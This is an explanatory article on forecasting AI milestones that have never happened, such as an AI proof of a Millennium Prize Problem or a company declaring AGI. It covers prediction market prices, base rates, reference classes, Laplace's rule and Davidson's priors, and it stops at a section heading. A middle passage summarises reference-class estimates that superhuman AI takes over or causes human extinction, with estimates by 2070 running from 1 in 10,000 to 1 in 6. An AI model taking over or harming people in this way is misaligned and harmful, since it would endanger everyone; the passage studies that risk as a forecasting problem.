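# Forecasting AI milestones that have never happened: base rates, resolution windows and prediction market prices

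## What does it mean to forecast something that has never happened?

Forecasting an AI milestone means giving a probability that a stated advance in artificial intelligence (AI) will happen by a stated date. Many of the advances people ask about have never happened before, such as an AI system proving a famous conjecture or passing a given score on a hard test. Forecasters cannot count past cases of these events, as they can with rain or election results, so they have to work from comparable firsts in other fields, trends in what AI systems can do, and the estimates or prices that other people have put on the same event.

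One such question on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, is *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for solving each one. Grigori Perelman had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, so six remained when the question opened.

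The question's title doesn't specify how much human help an AI system may have or what counts as a solution. The resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a question ends as Yes or No, specify both. They require a peer-reviewed paper in a recognised journal or a submission that Clay has officially accepted, and this evidence must show that an AI system generated the proof. People may design, train and prompt the system, but they may not add any new mathematical insight. For a Yes, the event must happen within the resolution window, which closes on 1 January 2030.

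Somebody also has to decide whether the event has happened. On Manifold, that is normally the person who wrote the question. On Kalshi, a market where people bet real money, only an official announcement by the Clay Institute counts for the contract on the next Millennium Prize, according to the rules reproduced in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*

Changing any of these parts can change the probability. A proof worked out jointly by a mathematician and an AI system would be front-page news, but the Manifold question might still resolve No.

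### Why neither 0% nor "unknown" will do

An event that has never happened has a historical frequency of zero, but so did every other event before its first occurrence, so the probability can still be above zero. No American president had resigned until Richard Nixon did in August 1974. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter of teaching notes on forecasting, uses presidential resignation to argue that even if no president had ever resigned, 0% would probably be the wrong forecast for the next one.

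Also, no evidence can raise a forecast of 0%. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, multiplies the earlier odds by a factor that measures how strongly new evidence favours the event. Zero times any factor is still zero, so a forecaster who began at 0% would have to stay there even after seeing a correct proof.

"Unknown" is an inadequate answer because people have to act anyway. Suppose a mathematics journal could spend $50,000 now on a procedure for checking machine-written proofs, which would save it $1 million if an AI system solved a Millennium problem before 2030. The spending pays for itself, on average, if the probability of that is above 5%. An editor who answers "unknown" and spends nothing has acted as if the probability were below 5%, without estimating it.

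The probability of an unprecedented event is still hard to estimate. Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster (a person selected for high measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments), describes two ways to do it. One is to follow a chain of events forward, as a pedestrian who sees a car coming can predict a collision without accident statistics. The other is to compare the event with more routine ones. He prefers a loose comparison to none, though it is a weaker guide than a close one.

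His examples from nuclear physics show that reasoning without a track record can succeed or fail. Before the first bomb test in 1945, the designers worried that the fireball might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen. They calculated that such a reaction would not sustain itself, and they were right. In 1954 the scientists behind the Castle Bravo test wrongly assumed that only one isotope of lithium would contribute to the explosion, and the bomb's yield was 2.5 times what they expected. Both groups had a better theory of their subject than anyone has of AI progress, which is a good reason not to put the probability of an unprecedented AI milestone close to 0 or 1.

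### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened, per opportunity or per year. The set of past cases from which a forecaster takes it is the reference class. The worked example in *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, written in November 2021, is whether Joe Biden would be president on 1 November 2024. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, which gives 84%. Biden had already served 288 days, so one can drop the five presidents who left office sooner than that, and 49 out of 53 is 92%. Actuarial tables for people of Biden's age put the risk of death at about 5.1% a year, or an 85% chance of surviving the term. Three reference classes give three answers, all fairly close together. (Biden was still president on that date.)

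The spread is usually wider for firsts. In the comments on Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved*, which covers solutions by humans or machines, a trader counted one solution in about 500 years of "cumulative problem time", a rate of 1 in 500 per problem per year. Six open problems over the seven years to 2030 make 42 problem-years, and 42/500 is 8.4%, which the trader rounded up to 9%.

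The figure of 500 seems to count from when mathematicians first posed each problem. Counting from 2000, when Clay announced the prizes, gives only about 140 problem-years (seven problems for three years, then six for about twenty). The same multiplication then gives 30%, more than triple the earlier answer, and the arithmetic doesn't show which starting date is right.

That freedom is easy to abuse. The same teaching notes cite an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. The writer put Trump in a class of candidates who are good with the media but "could never be president", found that nobody in this class had ever won, and adjusted the resulting 0% upwards for his polling. The definition of the class already assumed that Trump would lose. The notes recommend using the simplest class available or averaging over many ways of defining the class.

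### How to score a probability

A single outcome can hardly show that a forecast of 20% was wrong, since events with a 20% chance do happen. We can instead check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20%, about 20% happen. An event can happen for the first time only once, so the check has to pool many different questions. Calibration is also not enough by itself. If one question in ten resolves Yes, a forecaster who gives 10% to every question is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the likelier events from the others.

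The Brier score takes account of both things. It is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. An example uses three invented forecasts for one year, the last about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person in every area.

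| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI system solve a certain open problem? | 5% | No | (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 |
| Will an AI system pass 90% on a certain test? | 70% | Yes | (0.70 − 1)² = 0.0900 |
| Will an AI company announce AGI? | 20% | Yes | (0.20 − 1)² = 0.6400 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.7325, for an average score of 0.244. The forecaster leaned the right way on two questions out of three but still did barely better than someone who said 50% to everything, who would have scored 0.25, because one unlikely first came true. If the third forecast had been 0%, the score would have been 0.364. If the announcement had not come, the original 20% would have added only 0.04 to the total, and the score would have been 0.044. When a list of questions about firsts is short, one event can determine whether the same forecaster looks excellent or useless.

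### Where people make these forecasts

Metaculus is a forecasting site without betting. Its users enter probabilities or dates, and the site combines them into a community prediction. It has carried several questions about AI and the Millennium problems, with very different numbers on them:

- Two users, clearthis and Caracoa, in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, set a deadline of July 2025. The 73 forecasters who answered had a median of 1%.
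- Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) calls for a date, and requires independent work by the AI system and publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. In June 2026 the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035, with 26.5% on a date before 2030.
- The user isinlor (2020) asked whether AI would solve the next Millennium problem to fall. That stood at 38% in late 2025.

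These forecasts are consistent with one another. The July 2025 question had a short window, and the date question has strict criteria. isinlor's question is about who reaches the milestone first, so a high probability there is compatible with a long wait.

On a prediction market, people trade contracts instead of entering probabilities. Manifold uses play money, while Kalshi and Polymarket, which The Information described as the two biggest prediction markets, use real money. Their basic product is the binary contract, in which a Yes share pays $1 if the question resolves Yes and nothing if it resolves No.

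Suppose the share costs 30 cents. A buyer gains 70 cents on a Yes and loses 30 cents on a No. Someone who believes the probability of a Yes is p expects to get back p × $1 on average, so buying looks worthwhile when p is above 0.30 and selling when it is below. Trading pushes the price towards the level at which the two sides balance, which is why people commonly read 30 cents as 30%. The sites encourage this reading. For example, Polymarket showed 14% for *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* in May 2026 and presented it as what "the Polymarket crowd currently believes".

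Reading a price as a probability is a convention, and fees, thin trading and the long wait for a payout can all make the two differ. The Yes and No prices can also imply different probabilities. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* let traders bet that the AI company Anthropic would be worth between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion at its stock market debut. A Yes share cost 68.3 cents and a No share 37.3 cents, so buying both cost 105.6 cents, although the pair was certain to pay exactly $1. The page showed the chance as 66%, about halfway between the 68.3% implied by the Yes price and the 62.7% implied by the No price.

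Expert panels can produce forecasts without any trading. The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. It sends monthly sets of questions to more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Panellists give reasons for their forecasts, which a market price doesn't provide. In the early rounds, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium problem by 2040. The top quarter of experts said at least 81%, and the bottom quarter said 30% or less. Assistance is a much lower bar than the autonomy that the Manifold question requires, so the 60% can't be used directly as a forecast for that question.

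### Threshold firsts, named-problem firsts and declared firsts

AI milestones differ in what has to happen before people can agree that one has been reached, and this affects what evidence a forecaster can use.

A threshold first is the first time a system passes a stated level on a measured scale, such as 90% on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems). Forecasters can extend the trend in earlier systems' scores, but people can still dispute the measurement. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently AI systems learn new skills in unfamiliar environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it in September 2026 with special software around the model, and 62.7% with the neutral software that the benchmark's organisers provide to every developer. Whether Astra was the first system past 90% depends on which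 run counts.

A named-problem first happens when someone solves a particular open problem. There may be partial results, but no score rises steadily along the way, and a problem can show no visible progress until the week it is solved. In September 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim to have settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed it with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof step by step,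 and two organisations from the Lean community certified it the next day.

Even that may not settle the Manifold question, because a computer check is not a peer-reviewed paper and Alpöge's part could count as a "new mathematical insight", depending on how the wording is read. He says he directed the project towards a promising approach before Claude made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

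A declared first happens only when some person or body says that it has. The clearest case is AGI, for which no agreed scale exists. Kalshi has a contract on whether any company will announce AGI. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the rules require an explicit statement that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, and "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" do not count. When OpenAI's president Greg Brockman launched Astra, he said that people might look back on AGI's creation and decide that "it might be about this model", which probably falls short of the rule. A forecaster of this contract has to consider both what a company's systems can do and what the company gains or risks by using the word.

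One achievement can produce two kinds of first, years apart. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a named-problem first, and a Millennium Prize for it would be a declared first. The Clay Mathematics Institute's president, Martin Bridson, said in December 2026 that the institute had not decided what to do (The Week, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). Its rules, as summarised by MathWorld, require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication before the institute will consider a solution. A proof released in November 2026 therefore could not win the prize before late 2028.

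## Which earlier firsts can serve as a comparison?

The choice of earlier events to compare a first with often changes the forecast more than any later calculation does.

### The outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision making. The members guessed that it would take them about two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. According to the blog post *Major projects* (2013), the expert replied that about 40% of those teams had given up, that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and that the present team was slightly below average in resources and potential. *The outside view* reports that the work took eight years and that nobody ever used the curriculum.

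The expert knew all this when he made his own guess but hadn't thought to apply it. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, call his approach the inside view, a forecast built from the plan and the details of the case. A forecast from the outside view is based instead on how similar cases turned out. They argue that people tend to treat each problem as unique, which makes their forecasts too optimistic.

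In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) advise forecasters to start with the average of the reference class and move away from it only as far as their accuracy justifies. Suppose an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, while novels of its type sell 4,000 on average. If the editor correctly picks the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, a rough index of accuracy is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. An editor who was right only half the time would have an index of zero and should forecast the average. Hardly anyone has a long record of predicting which of two AI firsts will come sooner, so forecasters have reason to stay fairly close to the class average.

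Kahneman and Tversky thought that some problems have no usable reference class. They described the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as "essentially unique", so an expert would have to rely on evidence about the case itself. Many AI milestones look similar. Kahneman and Tversky's partial remedy was to predict a quantity that is easier to compare across cases. The costs of developing two very different products are hard to compare, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets are easier. Similarly, we have no record of arrival dates for AGI, but somebody could count how often AI companies have met the dates they announced for their own milestones.

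The outside view is now routine in public works. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005, and planners first applied it to a tram line in Edinburgh. The paper compares cost data from 70 years of transport projects. Forecasters of AI firsts have no comparable data, so the method's success with trams and railways is only weak evidence that it will work for them.

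### One event, many classes

Any event belongs to many classes, and these have different rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that it affects most other accounts of probability that say anything useful about what to believe, as well as those that define probability as a frequency. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief still needs a reason to choose 5% rather than 50%, and past frequencies provide one only after that person has chosen a class.

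Hájek answers that a probability is always relative to some description. A conjecture has one probability of being resolved this year given that it is famous, and a different one given that it concerns prime numbers. He concedes that this doesn't settle which description someone should use when making a decision.

A narrow reference class resembles the event being forecast more closely but may contain almost no examples, while a wide one offers more data from cases that may have little in common. For an AI proof of a famous conjecture, the narrowest natural class is famous conjectures that AI systems have already proved, which was empty until very recently. The widest is every open problem that anyone has worked on, including thousands of minor questions that someone solved in a week.

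*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can minimise the problem across a large set of predictions but can't solve it for an individual prediction, which is what a forecaster of a single first has to make.

### Counting a class of firsts

To build a reference class, the forecaster writes down the rule for inclusion before looking at any outcomes and includes attempts that failed or are still open. The forecaster then adds up the years people pursued each attempt and divides the number of successes by that total.

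A list drawn up before the outcomes were known is a useful starting point. In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert published 23 problems for the coming century, of which numbers 7 to 12 concern number theory. Suppose we take every question in those six problems that calls for one definite answer, and count only answers found by the end of 2025. Three of the problems ask for a general law or theory, so we exclude them. The other three contain five questions.

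| Question on Hilbert's list | Outcome by the end of 2025 | Years of pursuit since 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Are numbers such as 2^√2 transcendental (not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients)? | Yes, proved in 1934 | 34 |
| Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Open | 125 |
| Is every even number above 2 the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture)? | Open | 125 |
| Are there infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2? | Open | 125 |
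| Can one procedure decide whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution? | No, proved in 1970 | 70 |
| Total | 2 of 5 settled | 479 |

Two successes in 479 years is a rate of 0.42% a year, or about 1 in 240. Someone who had collected only solved problems would have found two successes in 104 years, or 1 in 52, a rate more than four times as high. This error is survivorship bias, in which only the cases that ended well get into the sample. Lists of firsts are always prone to it, because people write histories of the telephone and the aeroplane but seldom of machines that nobody managed to build.

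The years before 1900 have to stay out too, although Goldbach raised his question in 1742. If somebody had answered it in 1850, Hilbert would not have listed it. For problems on his list, the earlier years could contain nothing but failures, and including them would push the rate down artificially. (By the same reasoning, a count for the Millennium problems should start in 2000.)

Two successes are very few to base a rate on. If solutions arrive at random at a constant rate, the standard 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.05% to 1.5% a year, a factor of 30. If we extend the count to the end of 2026 and accept the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, there are three successes in 482 years, or 0.62% a year, so a single event raises the estimate by half.

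As with the 3% forecast for Trump, someone could use the same table to pick a class that suits their conclusion. A sceptic could say that only the questions about prime numbers are comparable, and report no successes in 375 years. An enthusiast could exclude those questions as unusually hard, and report one success every 52 years. Both rules sound reasonable, but each person would have chosen theirs after seeing the outcomes.

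Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports a larger count by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates when people posed and settled them, and it updated the list in 2020. It included the open conjectures by using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For each age at which a conjecture was settled, the method takes the conjectures still open just before that age and calculates what share of them stayed open past it. Multiplying these shares up to any given age gives the fraction still open at that age. An unsolved conjecture is counted only up to its present age.

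The result closely fits a constant rate with a half-life of 117 years, so half of the conjectures are still open 117 years after being posed. The annual rate is ln 2 / 117 = 0.59%, or about 1 in 170. Bergal points out that keeping the open cases doesn't remove every bias. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which makes the rate look too high, but a conjecture may also become famous for staying open a long time, which makes the rate look too low. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

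The old rate may no longer apply, because these counts describe mathematicians working almost entirely without AI. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) reported that AI models, with varying levels of autonomy, had solved over half of the First Proof problems, a set of research questions meant to test them. Scientific American reported more mixed results on the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Language models mostly helped with a kind of literature search, but in at least two cases a model produced an original proof with little human input. So the chance that someone, human or machine, will settle a given conjecture next year is probably higher than 1 in 170. A forecast about AI also needs the chance that the solver will be an AI system, and the historical data contain no information on that.

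### Four classes for AGI

The best-known attempt to apply reference classes to an AI first is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson set out to estimate the probability that AGI would arrive by the end of 2036. His definition also requires that AGI cost no more than a human doing the same work.

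Davidson's calculation needs a first-trial probability, which is the probability assigned to success on the first attempt, before any record exists. He counted each calendar year of sustained AI research, starting from 1956, as one trial. He used four reference classes to estimate or limit the first-trial probability.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson finds the class |
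|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; conservative estimate 1 in 300; optimistic estimate 1 in 50 | Most informative |
| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, or on a stricter assumption below 1 in 300 | Weakly informative |
| Technological developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
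| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

The class of technologies that a serious field is trying to build is based on 11 successes in areas such as physics, medicine and transport, with a median completion time of 75 years. Davidson gives this class the most weight because AI researchers are trying to build AGI and experts regard it as feasible in principle. He acknowledges the selection bias in a list that includes only successes and tries to correct for it in his conservative estimate, which implies a 25% chance of success within 100 years of effort. A less selective list might include the ancient ambitions one reviewer suggested, such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. People have achieved only the last of these, so including them would lower the rate.

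Technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 can serve as a check on the method. If a forecaster gave each one the same generous chance as AGI, the total might imply an absurd number of breakthroughs. Davidson supposes that ten transformative technologies are in progress and that fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, will arrive within ten years. Simple division would give a limit of 0.5 / (10 × 10), or 1 in 200 a year for each technology. His limit of 1 in 100 is looser, presumably because it applies to the first year of effort and the annual chance falls as failures accumulate. He thinks the check is right in principle but puts very little trust in the numbers.

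The argument for using transformative developments as a comparison is that AGI would be one, so it can't be more likely in a given year than a transformative development of any kind. Davidson assumes that history contains two such developments and that the chance of one in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress. He admits that very few past developments, and possibly none, had an impact comparable to AGI's.

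The conjecture class is the AI Impacts count. It has better data than any other class, but Davidson ranks it last because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like developing AGI. For a forecast about a named conjecture, though, the mathematical data would be the obvious place to start.

Davidson settled on a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for the first-trial probability, without using a formula to combine the classes. His central estimate was 1 in 300, and he said that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. Once he accounts for the years of failure since 1956, a first-trial probability of 1 in 3,000 gives a 0.52% chance of AGI by 2036, 1 in 300 gives 4.2%, and 1 in 50 gives 12%. Two people who accept the rest of his method can therefore get answers that differ by a factor of 23 because they interpret a single class differently.

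### How wide a single class can be

The spread can be even larger for events that are further from any precedent. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes for the harm superhuman AI might do. One class compares the arrival of such an AI to the arrival of a much more capable species, and estimates the share of other species that die out as a result. Over the equivalent of fifty years, the estimates in this class run from 0 to 67%, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.69% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.524%.

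Most of the spread comes from decisions about what to count. After humans arrived, 67% of the genera of megafauna (very large animals) went extinct, so that is the estimate if humans are the only relevant newcomers. But other great apes are intelligent too, and to Freitas-Groff's knowledge none of them has caused an extinction. Dividing the 67% by the four genera of great apes gives 16.8%, and dividing it by the 72 genera of primates gives 0.93%. He also included mammals that people introduced to islands. Each new predator there raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while new herbivores didn't raise it.

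The two averages differ by a factor of almost 13 because they treat extreme values differently. An arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest numbers, while a geometric mean, which Freitas-Groff calculates from the odds, gives small numbers much more influence. For example, the arithmetic mean of 67% and 0.1% is 33.6%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 4.3%. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with the next smallest value. Neither average is correct in general, and reporting only one hides a large part of the disagreement.

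Switching to another class changes the answer far more. Freitas-Groff also looked at plausible causes of human extinction whose risk somebody has estimated, such as asteroids, supernovae and biological weapons. The arithmetic mean for this class is 0.00539% over fifty years, less than a thousandth of the figure from the species class. He gives the species class the most weight, partly because many arguments about AI risk already rely on the comparison between humans and other animals. His estimates of the probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interprets and combines the classes. He calls the exercise rough and recommends adjusting its results.

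### When no class seems to fit

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of comparison as a basis for policy. They argue that a base rate is useful only to the degree that the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the event being forecast. Past tosses of a coin are a very good guide to future ones. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which is good enough for insurance. Choosing comparable past cases is harder for geopolitical events and, in their view, much harder still for human extinction from AI. In their view, the extinction of animals and the industrial revolution can't be used to predict whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster would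 need to know.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the difference as "a matter of degree, not kind", and they don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events. They quote a counterargument from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who considered whether Greece would leave the euro, which no country had done as of 2015. Tetlock pointed out that an exit would also be a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced change of currency, all of which have precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such comparisons can work in geopolitics, but they think extinction from AI is far more unusual than anything on Tetlock's list.

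Freitas-Groff addresses a related complaint, that the two sides of an argument will just trade reference classes back and forth. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of their rates suggests a reasonable range, and that comparing them shows which class a person must accept to reach a high or a low number. In his own results, the high numbers depend heavily on what humans did to other animals. Davidson similarly hopes that several weak arguments can together narrow the range. This works best if the classes are wrong in different directions. If they all come from a world in which humans did nearly all the research, adding another such class won't correct the error they share.

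A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that its claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction is also a judgement about likelihood without a good reference class. This is a fair criticism of their policy conclusion, but it doesn't make any of the classes more informative. A range of 0 to 67% is a reason not to be certain, but it gives very little help with choosing a number inside it.

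The objection is weaker for AI milestones than for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider forecasts of benchmark scores and economic effects more achievable, because these events are less rare and forecasters can build a track record on them. The objection therefore applies least to threshold firsts. AI systems have passed many benchmark levels, and a forecaster can count how long each one took, as well as how long the unreached levels have stood so far. Named-problem firsts are in between. Centuries of conjectures provide a rate at which human mathematicians solve them, but AI may already have changed that rate.

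The objection is strongest for declared firsts, especially AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it can be hard or impossible to determine whether someone has achieved AGI, even with a fixed definition. A good reference class for the Kalshi contract would be earlier companies that stood to gain or lose billions of dollars by applying a disputed word to their own product, but it is hard to name even a handful.

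## How does a record with no successes become a probability?

For many milestones that have never been reached, the most reliable evidence is that people have tried for a known number of years without success. The observed success rate is zero after either two years or two hundred, but two hundred years of failure are much stronger evidence that the task is hard. To turn such a record into a probability, a forecaster has to combine it with an assumption about how likely success was before anyone tried.

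### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, treats each day as a trial that can succeed or fail. The same rule applies to a record that contains only failures.

Laplace assumed that every trial has the same chance of success, p, regardless of how the other trials turned out. Nobody knows p, so he also assumed that, before the first trial, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior.

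We can work out the consequences without calculus. Draw p as a random number between 0 and 1. For each trial, draw another random number and count the trial as a success if that number is smaller than p, which happens with probability p. A run of n failures then means that p is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers. Each of these is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1). By the same argument, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second chance by the first gives the probability that the next m trials all fail, given that n have failed already:

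P(no success in the next m trials) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

P(at least one success in the next m trials) = m/(n + m + 1)

For a single trial, m is 1 and the chance is 1/(n + 2). *Base Rates and Reference Classes* gives someone who was late to the first two meetings a 25% chance of arriving on time to the next. None of the 36 presidencies before Richard Nixon's had ended in a resignation, so the rule would have given his a 1/38, or 2.6%, chance of ending that way.

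*Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's report by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, offers a simple way to remember the formula. The forecaster adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the share of successes. After n real failures, that share is 1/(n + 2). Each failure lowers the estimate because it makes small values of p more plausible, though p itself never changes.

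### The same record in days and in years

When someone keeps turning up late to meetings, each meeting is clearly a trial. Research goes on continuously, so we have to choose a unit of time to count as a trial, and that choice affects the probability. Suppose people have worked on a problem for two years without solving it, and we want the chance that they will solve it in the third. If each year is a trial, n is 2 and the answer is 1/4, or 25%. If each day is a trial, n is 730 and m is 365, and the answer is 365/1,096, or 33%.

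The probability Laplace's rule gives depends on how the record is divided into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of two seismologists estimating the chance of an earthquake in the next ten years, in a region that has had none for the past ten. One treats the past decade as a single failed trial and gets 1/3. The other counts ten failed yearly trials and gets 10/21, or 48%.

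The two seismologists disagree because they started from different priors. Before looking at any data, the first gave a 50% chance to an earthquake in a given decade. The second gave a 50% chance to an earthquake in the first year, which works out to 91% for the first decade. A uniform prior on the chance per year is a different assumption from a uniform prior on the chance per decade.

Shorter trials give higher answers, but only up to a limit. As the trials get shorter, n and m both grow, and the 1 in m/(n + m + 1) matters less and less. Let T be the length of the record and t the length of the period ahead. In the limit,

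P(at least one success within t) = t/(T + t)

Sevilla and Erdil recommend the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule for a record with no successes. After two years of failure, the chance of success in the third year is 1/(2 + 1), or 33%, and measuring time in months instead of years gives the same result. When the period ahead is as long as the record, the chance is always 50%.

The formula still assumes that the event happens at a constant average rate, and it depends on the prior chosen for that rate. Sevilla and Erdil first tried a prior that stays the same when the unit of time changes, but with an empty record it gave the absurd result that the event would certainly not happen. To avoid this, they had to add one virtual success, as Laplace's rule in effect does. This makes very low rates less likely, so they warn that the formula gives poor guidance when there are good reasons to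 expect a long wait.

They also warn against using the formula when the record is much shorter than the forecast period. One day after a project begins, for example, it gives a 365/366 chance, over 99%, of success within the next year.

The forecaster also has to decide when the record starts. Suppose a forecaster in mid-2025 wants to estimate the chance that an AI system will solve a Millennium problem before 2030, knowing only that none has done so yet. Counting from the announcement of the prizes in 2000, T is 25 years and t is 4.5 years, so the chance is 4.5/29.5, or 15%. If the forecaster argues that earlier AI systems had no chance and counts from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, T is about 2.5 years and the chance rises to 64%.

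### Why Laplace's rule overrates unprecedented events

Before any trials have taken place (n = 0), Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first one. Before George Washington took office, it would have given a 50% chance of him resigning. Under the same rule, the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which is usually considered the start of AI as a field, should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. With monthly rather than yearly trials, the ten-year figure would have been 99%.

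Davidson argues that the strange starting point of Laplace's rule matters for much longer than people assume, even once there is a record to update on. Under the rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it didn't arrive in earlier years. But people already had another reason in 1956, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. A forecaster who ignores that reason starts with a probability that is too high, and it is still too high after updating on the failures.

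The size of the error depends on how long the record is relative to the wait people could have expected. Suppose a reasonable chance for the first year was 1 in 300. After 64 failures, Laplace's rule gives 1 in 66 for the next year, while a forecaster who started at 1 in 300 and updated as described below would be at 1 in 364, which is lower by a factor of 5.5. After 3,000 failures, the two estimates would be 1 in 3,002 and 1 in 3,300, so the starting point would hardly matter, but few AI milestones have a record nearly that long.

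Davidson gives the example of a new building that has stood for one month. Someone who reasons from the record alone would guess that it will stand for about another month. This forecast is silly because we know that most buildings last much longer.

Replacing the uniform prior with another standard one doesn't fix the problem. The Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1, is equivalent to adding half a success and half a failure to the record. Like the uniform prior, it gives 50% for the first trial, but its estimate falls faster as failures accumulate. For AGI by the end of 2036, this change alone reduces the forecast from 20% to 11%. Both priors are supposed to represent ignorance, so ignorance alone can't justify either number.

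### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's model of repeated trials but lets the forecaster choose four inputs.

| Input | What it controls | Value under Laplace's rule | Davidson's value in the basic AGI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, f | The chance of success on the first trial | 1/2 | 1/300 |
| Virtual successes, v | How firmly the forecaster holds to f as failures accumulate | 1 | 1 |
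| Start of the record | Which failures count | 1956 | 1956 |
| Definition of a trial | What counts as one failure | One calendar year | One calendar year |

The formula for the next trial comes from adding imaginary observations, as before. The forecaster starts with v virtual successes and enough virtual failures to make the share of successes equal to f, which means v/f virtual observations altogether. After n real failures, the share is v/(v/f + n). Dividing the top and bottom by v gives

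P(success on the next trial) = 1/(1/f + n/v)

Setting f to 1/2 and v to 1 turns this back into Laplace's 1/(n + 2). For the simple case of v = 1, we can also multiply out the chances of m further failures, as in the derivation above, and get

P(at least one success in the next m trials) = m/(1/f + n + m − 1)

The value of f comes from the reference classes described earlier.

#### How firmly to hold the starting estimate

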